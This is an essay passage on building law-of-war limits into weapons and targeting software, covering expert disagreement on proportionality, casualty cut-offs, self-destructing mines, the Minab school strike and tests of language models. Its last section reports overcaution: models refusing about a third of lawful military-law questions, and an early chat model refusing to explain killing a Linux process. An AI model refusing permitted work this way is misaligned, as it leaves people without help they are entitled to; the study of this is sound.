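Engineers can't get the right answers from the results of past attacks either. A photograph can prove that a recogniser mislabelled a digger as a tank, but proportionality depends on what the commander reasonably expected at the time, as an article in JUSTICE (2026) stresses. If a shell kills nine people instead of the expected five, the attack may still have been lawful. Even when people agree on the death toll, they can disagree about whether an attack was proportionate, as they did over Israeli strikes in May 2023. Those strikes killed three senior members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad and ten other people, including women and children, according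 to *Proportionality in Warfare* (Shapira and Shafran Gittleman, 2023).

### Asking 523 experts for a number

Experts sometimes agree on an answer even when no formula gives it. *Unreliable Protection* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Mandel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether they agree about proportionality. The study recruited 289 academics from eleven countries who worked on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli military officers and, for comparison, 960 members of the American public.

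Each participant read about two attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a relatively small airbase. In both descriptions, the attacker had no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate then chose one of four answers: to permit the attack only if it put no civilian life at risk, to permit it with almost any number of civilian deaths, to write down the highest number of civilian deaths they would permit, or to say that they had no reasoned answer. The researchers also varied some details that should not matter, such as the order of the two attacks. They had some participants first judge an attack that would kill 30 civilians, to test whether this figure influenced their answers.

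The table covers the participants who wrote down a number. The "middle half" columns give the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

| Group | Headquarters: median deaths permitted | Headquarters: width of middle half | Airbase: median deaths permitted | Airbase: width of middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 450 | 50 | 85 |
| Officers | 50 | 183 | 50 | 80 |
| Public | 47.5 | 90 | 40 | 88 |

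A quarter of these academics would permit no more than 50 deaths for the headquarters, and another quarter would permit 500 or more. Even the 40th and 60th percentiles were 100 deaths apart. In the hybrid design, the highest permitted number of deaths is *p* multiplied by the military advantage. If an academic who answered 50 and one who answered 500 agreed about the value of the headquarters, the second would have to set *p* ten times as high as the first.

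The experts seemed to understand the principle but disagreed about how to apply it. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the airbase, though the officers' median was 50 for both. According to Statman and colleagues, lawyers answered much like philosophers, and officers who had seen combat much like those who had not. Nationality mattered more, with American academics and officers permitting more deaths than their foreign counterparts and agreeing less among themselves. The researchers wanted the range covering the middle half of each group's answers to be no wider than the group's median, but no group achieved this for either target. American officers were furthest from it, with a range 5.43 times their median for the headquarters.

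Averaging the answers would not resolve the disagreement, because an engineer would still have to choose which average to use. A few participants gave enormous numbers, so the officers' mean for the headquarters was 11,448 deaths while their median was 50. Programming a weapon with the mean would allow more than two hundred times as many deaths as programming it with the median. The median is the more sensible statistic, but no treaty makes the median officer's opinion the law, and a sample with more Americans would probably have a higher median.

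Politics also affects these judgements. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* summarises a 2016 experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged a planned targeted killing. The researchers varied the importance of the goal and the severity of the harm, and the lawyers responded to both in the expected direction. But the chance that a lawyer would call a given operation proportionate was 90.9 per cent among hawks, 78.1 per cent among centrists and 52.1 per cent among doves. A model trained on lawyers' verdicts would therefore partly reflect their politics.

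### What the experiment leaves open

The study may overstate how much officers would disagree in a real headquarters. Kremnitzer points out that participants may have had different ideas of what the target was worth. Someone who imagined that losing its headquarters would end the enemy's resistance could reasonably permit more deaths than someone who expected a deputy to take over by evening. The design cannot separate disagreement about the target's value from disagreement about how many civilian deaths a given military advantage justifies. The participants also answered without intelligence reports, legal advisers or colleagues to argue with, and only 99 of the 234 officers gave a number for each target. If a real targeting staff did agree more closely, that might only be because its members were deferring to the general.

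The experiment also can't show that no right answer exists. Statman and colleagues note that no empirical test can establish whether a value judgement is true, and that experts could all agree on a mistake. But an engineer can't correct code to match a right answer that nobody can identify, so she faces the same practical problem as if there were none.

In another of the printed replies, the lawyer Amichai Cohen raises a more basic objection. He describes the view that the treaty's drafters deliberately left "excessive" vague, and that proportionality protects civilians mainly by requiring care. On this view, commanders must take the usual precautions, leave the decision to whoever knows most about the likely effects, and investigate afterwards. Cohen says that no court has convicted anyone for excessive harm alone, and that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of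 breaching proportionality, the attackers had also failed to take all precautions.

This view makes the programmers' task easier, since software can check whether anyone has looked at the building in the past hour or whether a legal adviser has signed the order. But most of Cohen's duties no longer apply in the experiment's scenarios. The attacker has no gentler option left, civilians will still die, and somebody has to decide whether to attack, which can't be settled with a checklist of precautions.

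Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman think that experts can reliably recognise plainly excessive harm, and that the drafters may have had only such cases in mind. A machine could then block plainly excessive attacks and refer the others to a person. Most attacks fall between the extremes, however, so a person would still have to judge most of them. For doubtful cases, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Statman suggest that states might refrain from attacking unless their existence is at stake. A machine could follow that default too, if someone specified which cases count as doubtful and whether the state's existence was at stake.

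Kremnitzer's proposal comes closest to producing the answers that engineers need. Because courts have left so few precedents, he would hold mock trials with a forum of experienced commanders, prosecutors, public defenders and judges. Their verdicts could serve as a test set. A machine that matched those verdicts would be applying that forum's judgement, and an American forum might well reach different verdicts from an Israeli one. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later work by three of the original researchers, turns instead to virtue ethics, which is concerned with the character of the person deciding and is of little use to someone who has to set *p*.

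### How American planners estimate civilian casualties

Armed forces have to judge proportionality whether or not experts agree, and they have turned part of the work into a procedure. The American version, collateral damage estimation, follows the rules in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) and later revisions.

Planners keep a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and religious buildings. For a proposed target, an analyst works through up to five levels of analysis, moving to the next only if civilians or their property still appear to be at risk. The analyst relies mainly on tables that list each weapon's "collateral effects radius", the distance within which it could harm people or objects other than the target.

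Level 1 is an initial check of the target's surroundings. Level 2 examines precision-guided weapons in general, and level 3 examines the particular weapons that could do the job. At level 4 the analyst refines the result by considering ways to reduce the harm, for example with a fuse that detonates the bomb below ground. If people would still be in danger, the analyst estimates casualties at level 5. In simplified form, the calculation for each building is

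expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × casualty factor.

The density of people comes from tables for different kinds of building, and the casualty factor, which depends on the weapon, is the share of those people expected to be harmed. Suppose a weapons workshop stands beside a block of flats, and a bomb would affect 1,600 square metres of the flats. With one person per 40 square metres during the day, 40 people would be at risk. If the casualty factor is 0.3, the estimate is 12. At night, when twice as many people are at home, it is 24. (All these figures are invented.)

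People can learn to estimate civilian casualties consistently. A Joint Chiefs of Staff syllabus from August 2026 describes a five-day course that qualifies analysts, with 18.5 hours of instruction and 12 hours of exercises. Two graduates using the same tables should get about the same number, which investigators can later compare with what happened. A source quoted by Defense Daily argues that the military could recalibrate the method if it systematically overestimates or underestimates civilian casualties. Engineers can therefore improve the estimates by checking them against results and correcting the method, including in software such as the ethical governor's damage estimator.

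The instruction requires commanders to use the method when they assess proportionality. But none of the five levels assigns a number to military advantage, so an analyst who has finished level 5 has estimated only the expected civilian harm.

### Casualty cut-off values

A casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which an attack needs higher approval. American forces called theirs the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, or NCV. A former official told BuzzFeed News, in *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, that the number determined which level of commander had to approve a strike. According to Defense Daily, if the estimate was too high for the strike commander to approve, he had to appeal to a superior, and the request could go as far as the defence secretary.

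The values have varied widely. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq the value was 30, according to American documents released by WikiLeaks and cited by WBUR (2016), and strikes at that level needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, or President George W. Bush. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017) put the value for Afghanistan at zero, because civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government. Adams (2017), a US Army major, reported that it could also be as low as zero in the war against Islamic State, in which case a single expected civilian death sent the decision to the president or the defence secretary. Adams complained that this could take days when the people on the spot had minutes. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) reported that American commanders had since gained more latitude.

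These changes followed strategy and politics. The treaty's wording did not change between 2003 and 2016, and civilians in Mosul had the same legal status as civilians in Kabul.

### The thresholds reported in Gaza

The most disputed figures come from Israel's war in Gaza. Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas* describes an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them, whose claims Dawn repeats, said the army decided in the first weeks of the war that it could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior Hamas operative marked by Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants. According to the investigation, which Green Social Thought republished, the army had previously permitted no civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking militants.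 The army allegedly accepted many more civilian deaths for senior targets. One officer said he and his colleagues knew a strike on a battalion commander would kill over 100 civilians.

In a statement to the Guardian, the army replied that its procedures require an assessment of the expected advantage and harm for each target, that it does not make these assessments by category, and that it does not strike when the expected harm is excessive. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting* defends the use of thresholds. A more senior commander must decide on any strike that exceeds the threshold, and the original commander must still judge whether any other strike is proportionate. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the opposing accounts of how the army used its AI tools.

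A line of code that lets a strike proceed to the next step if 20 or fewer deaths are expected would fit both accounts. On the army's account, the next step is a judgement about that particular strike. If the officers' account is right and the threshold worked as an allowance, the next step may have been the attack itself. An outsider who saw only the number 20 could not tell which system was in use.

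The accuracy of the estimates also matters. According to Fortune (2024), the officers said some systems often misjudged how many people were in a building. Just Security reports that the army typically did not watch a home to see how many people were inside before bombing it, and based its proportionality analysis on a rough estimate. If the estimate is 10 and 25 people are at home, a cut-off of 20 will not stop the strike or send it to anyone more senior.

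### One strike, four cut-offs

Bombing the workshop beside the flats is expected to kill 12 civilians by day or 24 by night, if we count every casualty as a death. The table shows how different cut-offs would apply to this example. For comparison, we include the figures alleged in Gaza and treat them as ordinary cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Where sources report it | By day (12 deaths) | By night (24 deaths) |
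|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Afghanistan; at times, the war against Islamic State | Needs higher approval | Needs higher approval |
| 15 | Gaza, lower alleged figure | Local commander may decide | Needs higher approval |
| 20 | Gaza, upper alleged figure | Local commander may decide | Needs higher approval |
| 30 | Iraq after the 2003 invasion | Local commander may decide | Local commander may decide |

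The daytime strike fails the strictest limit and passes the other three, although the bomb, the workshop and the people in the flats are the same in every row. If a programmer treated "may decide" as "lawful", whether the strike was lawful would depend on which army's orders he had loaded.

The table can't show whether the deaths would be excessive, because it leaves out what the workshop does. If the workshop repairs old rifles, killing 12 neighbours could be excessive even where the cut-off is 30. If its staff are about to send out missiles that will hit a crowded city tonight, 24 deaths might be proportionate even where the cut-off is zero. The file would then go to the president, who would have to make the same judgement as the local commander without any help from the cut-off.

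A cut-off also applies to each strike separately. With a limit of 15, an army could carry out a hundred daytime strikes like this one, with 1,200 expected deaths in total, without having to refer any of them to a higher commander.

### Is an explicit number still better than none?

Even an imperfect number has advantages. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who once advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Defense Daily that cut-off values force the military to discuss, before it enters a conflict, how much civilian harm is acceptable. The experiment with officers strengthens her case, because without a shared number that makes every officer stop at the same point and ask for approval, whether the people in the flats live or die may depend on which officer is on duty. A machine can also enforce this kind of rule well. Engineers can give it an estimate of 24 and a limit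 of 20 and check that it refuses to release the weapon without a senior officer's approval.

A single limit on civilian deaths makes decisions consistent regardless of who makes them, but it also treats a sentry and a missile factory alike. Most experts would accept more deaths for the factory. An army could set a different limit for each class of target, as Israel appears to have done in Gaza for junior operatives and commanders, according to the officers' account. Someone would then have to justify each limit, which requires the coefficient that nobody could supply.

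Being able to inspect a number is useful only if people outside the army can see it. The estimation method is partly public, because the American Civil Liberties Union has posted the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 version. The limits are harder to find, and most of the figures above come from leaks, former officials or anonymous sources. The Cipher Brief, discussing a partly declassified report on strikes between 2015 and 2017, noted continuing confusion about how many civilian deaths the American military considered acceptable. A published number would at least let citizens ask why an Afghan life counted for more than an Iraqi one. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018, which has left citizens with less to inspect.

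An official limit might also distort the judgement it is meant to support. In the experiment, the irrelevant figure of 30 deaths influenced the academics and the public, although the researchers found no such effect among officers. If a limit influences commanders in the same way, a commander who would have refused a strike expected to kill 19 people may approve it because the limit is 20.

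## What happened when legal limits were built into real weapons and targeting systems?

A casualty limit works only if officers estimate deaths honestly and stop when the estimate is too high. For more than a century, some treaties have instead required manufacturers to build limits into the weapons themselves, and the earliest of these limits did not need a computer.

### Mines that must disarm themselves

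During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to 1905, both navies laid sea mines off the coast of north-east Asia, and many drifted away. China's delegate told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians on fishing and coastal trading boats. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII in response. Under Article 1, a contact mine with no anchor must become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it misses its target.

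These conditions concern only the state of the weapon, so a device can meet them without recognising a ship. A switch on an anchored mine can detect whether the mooring cable is taut and cut the firing circuit when it goes slack. A torpedo can open a valve at the end of its run, fill with water and sink. The convention's second article forbids laying contact mines off an enemy's coast with the sole aim of intercepting merchant ships. No switch can apply that rule, because the same mine in the same place does not break it if the admiral also hopes to sink warships.

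Even a rule this simple depends on someone installing the switch and on the switch working. The convention let states that did not yet have such mines promise to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", without setting a deadline. In September 2022, a drifting mine exploded against a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine had already blamed each other for mines adrift there. Whoever laid this one, it either had no safety device or had one that failed.

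The rules for landmines are more exact. An army can scatter mines from aircraft or artillery shells, and nobody can fence off or accurately map a minefield laid that way. In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons amended its protocol on mines to address this problem. The technical annex requires remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to be designed so that no more than 10 per cent of activated mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days of being laid. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, usually a battery that runs down. With both features, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

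Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them activate. The annex allows up to 1,000 to remain unexploded after 30 days and up to 10 to still work after 120. If 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the backup must disable at least 990 of them, or 99 per cent. The second limit is also much harder to test. If 29 mines in a row destroy themselves on time, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row, as with the trials of a robot's attacks.

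The leftover mines remain a problem even if the manufacturer meets both limits. A clearance team can't tell the 10 working mines from the 990 disabled ones, which still contain explosive, so it has to treat all 1,000 as live. Until the timer runs out, a mine will kill a farmer or a soldier who sets it off. The timer only limits how long badly placed mines stay active, so the commander still has to satisfy the duty of distinction by choosing where to put them.

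The same protocol is much vaguer about remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines. They need self-destruction or a similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible", and the backup must disable the mine once it no longer serves its military purpose. A timer cannot detect when that happens, so an engineer has to turn the standard into a rule by choosing a number of days, just as a programmer had to choose two hours for the warning to a hospital.

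### How well the timers worked

Manufacturers' tests made both mines and cluster munitions look more reliable than they were. In the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines over Iraq and Kuwait. The Pentagon claimed that roughly one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, which implies about a dozen failures. But in 2002 Congress's audit office reported that a contractor clearing just one of Kuwait's seven sectors had found more than a thousand unexploded American mines.

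Those mines may still have been within the 10 per cent limit that states later agreed, which for 118,000 mines is 11,800. The number from one sector isn't enough to tell, because nobody knows how many lay in the others. Some of the mines may never have armed after they landed, and these would not count against the limit because the annex counts only activated mines, although deminers still have to deal with them.

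Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets that are meant to explode on impact. Israel fired a type called the M85 into southern Lebanon in 2006, and one version had a fuse designed to destroy any bomblet that did not explode on impact shortly after it landed. Tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would fail. Norwegian People's Aid, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the weapons specialist Colin King examined strike sites and put the failure rate for this version at around 10 per cent.

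A 10 per cent failure rate is worse for these bomblets than for mines that comply with the annex, because the bomblets have no battery that disables them when it runs down. Of 10,000 bomblets, about 1,000 would remain. The M85's backup also shares some parts with the main fuse, so both may fail if a bomblet tumbles or hits a branch and does not arm properly. The mine's timer and battery are less likely to fail together, although a mine that breaks on landing may lose both.

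Many governments concluded that better self-destruct timers weren't enough. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits all anti-personnel mines, including those that self-destruct. The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and has both electronic self-destruction and electronic self-deactivation. The United States and Russia have joined neither treaty but remain bound by the 1996 limits.

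The 1996 limits still show what makes a legal rule easy to encode. The mine only has to measure time. The treaty specifies the permitted failure rate, so programmers don't have to choose one, and engineers can test the mechanism without asking lawyers to judge each result. When the battery dies, the mine becomes harmless without any further action. An army also loses little when an old mine stops working, so it has less reason to resist this limit than one that prevents its aircraft from firing in battle.

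### Lists of places not to attack

A no-strike list is also simple for a computer to apply, but it stays accurate only if people keep checking it against what is on the ground. American planners keep a separate restricted list of lawful targets that they may attack only under certain conditions.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to target a nearby Yugoslav military supply office but got its location wrong. Planners checked the aim point against databases of protected buildings, but the embassy had moved in 1996 and the databases still had its old address. The check did not reveal the mistake, and faster software using the same data would not have revealed it either.

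In October 2015, an American gunship attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, even though the hospital was on the military's no-strike list. The American military's investigation found that the crew had taken off early without loading the list, and that a communications fault then kept them from receiving it in flight. They were looking for a building the Taliban had seized and, working from a verbal description, mistook the hospital for it. A headquarters had both the hospital's coordinates and those the crew were about to fire on, but nobody there noticed in time that the two matched.

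A lock that prevented the gunship from firing until its crew had loaded a no-strike list could have saved the hospital. It would also have disarmed a gunship that had taken off early to support troops on the ground. Designers have to decide whether such a system should block or allow firing when it fails, and commanders will want to be able to override it. Mines that become inert when their batteries die don't raise this problem.

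Software can also restrict where a machine may go, if its users cannot change the software. In 2017 the Chinese manufacturer DJI added large areas of Iraq and Syria to the no-fly zones in its consumer drones, while Islamic State was using small drones to drop grenades. Companies were soon selling modifications that removed such limits. A state army has more control over its own equipment, but an armed group that buys or captures a drone has no reason to leave the limits in place.

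Restrictions on what a weapon may attack also require it to recognise the target, which is difficult. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot's crew fired in self-defence. The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered the many such missiles in use worldwide rather than the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friendly-identification system had probably failed as well. Mistakenly killing friendly pilots doesn't breach the duty to protect civilians, but similar criteria could just as easily match an airliner.

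### What current combat software restrains

The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets meant to fly alongside crewed ones. In April 2026 it requested nearly $1 billion for the first batch. Gerald Mako's *Compliance by Design II* (Lieber Institute, 2026) examines how companies are building legal requirements into the software, and describes several features that help people supervise the aircraft and check their behaviour afterwards.

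One is a runtime monitor, a program that watches the main software while it runs. If the aircraft is about to exceed the limits engineers have tested, the monitor can hold it back, switch it to a simpler mode or return control to a person. This is similar to Arkin's ethical governor. But the standard Mako cites for these monitors comes from aviation, where the aim is to stop complicated software from flying an aircraft dangerously. Typical limits might cover altitude, separation from other aircraft and the edge of a permitted area. A monitor can enforce these without distinguishing a military truck from a civilian one.

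Another feature is human-on-the-loop control, in which a person supervises the machine and can intervene but need not approve every step. In February 2026 a test aircraft flew for four hours using Sidekick, a program by Collins Aerospace. An operator on the ground gave high-level commands, which the software interpreted and carried out. Mako writes that the design lets the commander apply distinction and proportionality. Sidekick can present combined sensor data and recommend a decision, but a person still has to judge whether an attack would be lawful.

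The software also logs simulations and flights, which can help with a legal weapons review, in which a state examines whether a new weapon can lawfully be used. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires such reviews, and the United States, which has not ratified the protocol, conducts its own equivalent. Reviewers need to predict how the aircraft will behave in realistic conditions, and good records of earlier flights help them do this. However, a log could show that an aircraft stayed inside its permitted area and obeyed every command on a mission where the operator had chosen an unlawful target.

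The Air Force also wants to run different companies' software on the same aircraft. In April 2026 Northrop Grumman's test aircraft switched between three companies' programs during a three-hour flight. The common interfaces should make the programs' records easier to compare, and Mako thinks they remove some of the obstacles that proprietary systems create for reviewers. But a reviewer who has approved one program must still decide whether the approval covers another program or an updated version of the same one.

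Mako concludes that these features make compliance more feasible but do not solve the problems of human control. He warns that operators may rely too much on the software's recommendations, especially when supervising several aircraft at a fast pace. Companies may keep their algorithms secret from reviewers, and jamming may disrupt the sensors. His evidence supports the claim that current products can enforce technical limits and record what happened, but the companies have not shown that their software can recognise an unlawful attack that its operator has ordered.

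### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Its account of the causes comes mainly from officials involved in a Pentagon investigation, who spoke anonymously about its unpublished findings.

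Other counts differ. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll of 156 in early April: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Iranian officials may have left out three children whose remains searchers never found, which would explain the difference between 120 and 123. Other Iranian figures were higher. Reuters (2026) reported in late March that Tehran had counted more than 175 dead children and teachers. In May, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) cited Iranian state media for at least 168 dead children.

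The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. But the main American targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database, so the information never reached the people choosing targets.

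The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, because images that old would date from about 2019, when the walls and the pitch were already there. The officials' images may have been older or less clear than the report suggests, or nobody may have recognised what they showed. Each explanation would require a different remedy, and only the full investigation could establish which is right.

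In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. In its view, the United States had not updated its intelligence or confirmed that the building was a military objective, and had acted recklessly despite knowing of a substantial risk. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

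The mission also reported that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which may have been a second error. If planners believed the intelligence, relabelling the building as a school would not have disproved it. They would still have had to check whether the commander was there and, if he was, judge whether killing him could justify the expected deaths of the children.

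### What the inquiries found about AI

Before the war, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, entered the school's site into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven, a decision-support system made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps staff choose targets and coordinate attacks. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day, according to the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. Staff used Maven to do much of the work of preparing target lists in several minutes instead of hours.

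The officials said some staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Both accounts could be accurate, because a program can work as its contract requires while its users believe it does something else.

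None of this shows that AI chose the school or mistook it for a barracks. Lyngaas reports that American forces used AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, to flag possible targets in Iran, but in May it was unclear whether AI had played any part in the mistake at Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, published in October, repeats the later finding that overreliance on AI contributed to the mistake, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. That finding concerns how people used the software. Anonymous officials disclosed it, so outsiders cannot check how much weight the investigators gave to overreliance on AI.

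Other safeguards were missing. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake. The administration had demanded an overwhelming first attack, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The officials said this left less time to finalise the targets.

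CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that the information about the site was out of date, and that people had ignored the warnings. If so, staff's trust in software to find errors was only part of the problem. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports similar concerns from witnesses at a congressional hearing in September, who said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that use AI.

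### Rule, data or use

If software had always enforced its stored limits, it would have prevented some of these attacks but not others.

| Case | Main failure | Would strict enforcement have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| M85 bomblets, Lebanon | The self-destruct mechanism | Yes, because a working mechanism would have removed the leftover bomblets |
| Patriot battery, Iraq | The rule for classifying targets, which was too broad | No, because the jet fitted the rule |
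| Chinese embassy, Belgrade | Data: wrong target location and an old embassy address | No, because the embassy's real location was not on the list |
| Hospital, Kunduz | Use: the crew flew without the list | Yes, if the aircraft would not fire without one |
| School, Minab | Data, and how people used it | Only if a limit covered the age of the data |

The law was clear enough at Minab. A working school is a civilian object, and the attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target. A lock that checked the missile's aim point against the main database would still have allowed the strike, because the database listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The air force planner's list of protected sites has the same weakness, since it started to go out of date on the day he loaded it.

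Software could put a time limit on each target record, like the timer in a mine, and refuse to release a weapon if nobody had confirmed the target's status within, say, six months. This check needs only a clock and a recorded date. It would have stopped the Minab strike if the record showed how old the information was and no one could override the refusal. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. But the flags are only warnings, and staff in a hurry can ignore them.

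A time limit has weaknesses too. Six months is far too long for a school that an army might occupy for a week, and very short for a naval dockyard. If planners have to renew a thousand records before an attack, some may change the date without looking closely at the new image. The software would then show every record as up to date, and a commander might trust it more than before.

The cases also don't show how often built-in limits succeed. An accidental strike on an embassy leads to an inquiry, but when a planner drops a target because it is on a no-strike list, there is at most a note in a classified file. Armies could count how many proposed attacks their lists and locks stopped, and how many of those would have been unlawful. Without such figures, outsiders can study how the limits failed in known disasters but can't estimate the failure rate.

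## How well do trained AI models follow the law of war in tests?

Armies rarely publish how often their lists and locks stop an unlawful attack, but researchers can test a commercial AI model on hundreds of hypothetical attacks and count its unlawful choices. Several teams have done this with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The results matter in practice because American forces have already used Claude to help flag possible targets in Iran.

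### Learned tendencies and explicit checks

A programmer can read, edit or switch off each constraint in Arkin's ethical governor. A language model, by contrast, is a network of billions of numbers, called weights, that turn text into probabilities for what comes next. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of writing. They then train it further on examples and ratings of good answers, including refusals, until a refusal becomes the likely response to a harmful request. Researchers can't find a rule about hospitals by reading the weights, so they have to test how the model behaves.

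A trained model can learn to respond to the wrong feature of a request. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a user who asked how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. An early chat model refused on the grounds that harming living beings is wrong. Such mistakes have become less common, but nobody fixed them by correcting a line of code, because no line contained a rule that "kill" always refers to a living thing.

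Some developers train their models on written principles. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers in the light of a list of principles, and then trains on the improved versions. This brings the model closer to a written code, but *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) points out that such methods still rely on the model itself to decide whether and how to comply with a request. The principles influence the training, but they do not block an answer that violates them. (Companies may also restrict what military customers do with a model, as Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) describes in Anthropic's case.)

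Learned tendencies may also handle cases that no programmer anticipated. An explicit check would fail on the shopkeeper who points a shotgun at looters if nobody had written an exception for him, but a language model trained on a great deal of text about shops, thieves and wars may still recognise him as a civilian. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably models do this.

### 322 requests for a violation

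*From Rogue to Safe AI* (Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, 2025) tested eight models from late 2024 and early 2025 with 322 requests that openly asked for help violating the law of war. The requests were based on the 161 rules in the Red Cross's study of customary law. One was for tactics to terrorise a population into submission, and another for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. Each model answered each request with no follow-up. Three language models then voted on whether each answer was a refusal and whether it gave a reason.

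| Model | Refused | Refused and gave a reason | Same, after an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 24.5% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 99.1% | 7.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 36.0% | 91.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.8% | 80.1% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.0% | 56.2% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 93.5% | 74.1% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.2% | 35.4% | 58.7% |
| Mistral Large | 88.8% | 70.5% | 93.2% |

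Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every unlawful request, while Mistral Large failed to refuse 36 of them. But Mavi and colleagues also wrote lawful requests, such as how troops can distinguish themselves from civilians, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only about 66 per cent of these. A model can score well on refusals simply by tending to refuse any question about war, but one that turns away a third of lawful questions would be a poor legal adviser to a commander.

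The added instruction in the last column improved the results. It listed acts that the law prohibits or requires, and directed the model to mention, where relevant, that an act was illegal. With the instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to about 94 per cent of the lawful requests. The instruction also seems to have made Mistral Large refuse more often, because its share of refusals with a reason rose above its earlier share of all refusals. The improvement in explanations is less impressive, since a model could repeat the law in the instruction.

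A model can give reasons for its answer without identifying the right law. One request asked whether "we" could flog or publicly beat prisoners to deter others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied that this was not permitted, and cited the American constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, the UN Convention Against Torture and research on what deters criminals. This is a correct answer to a legal question, although Mavi and colleagues present it as an informative refusal. The model treated the question as one about ordinary prisons. That mistake is understandable because the request didn't mention a war, but the answer is little evidence of whether the model knows the rules on prisoners of war.

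Newer models may explain their refusals better. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72 per cent of GPT-4o's 144 unexplained refusals used the same wording, and that newer models' refusals were more varied and included reasons.

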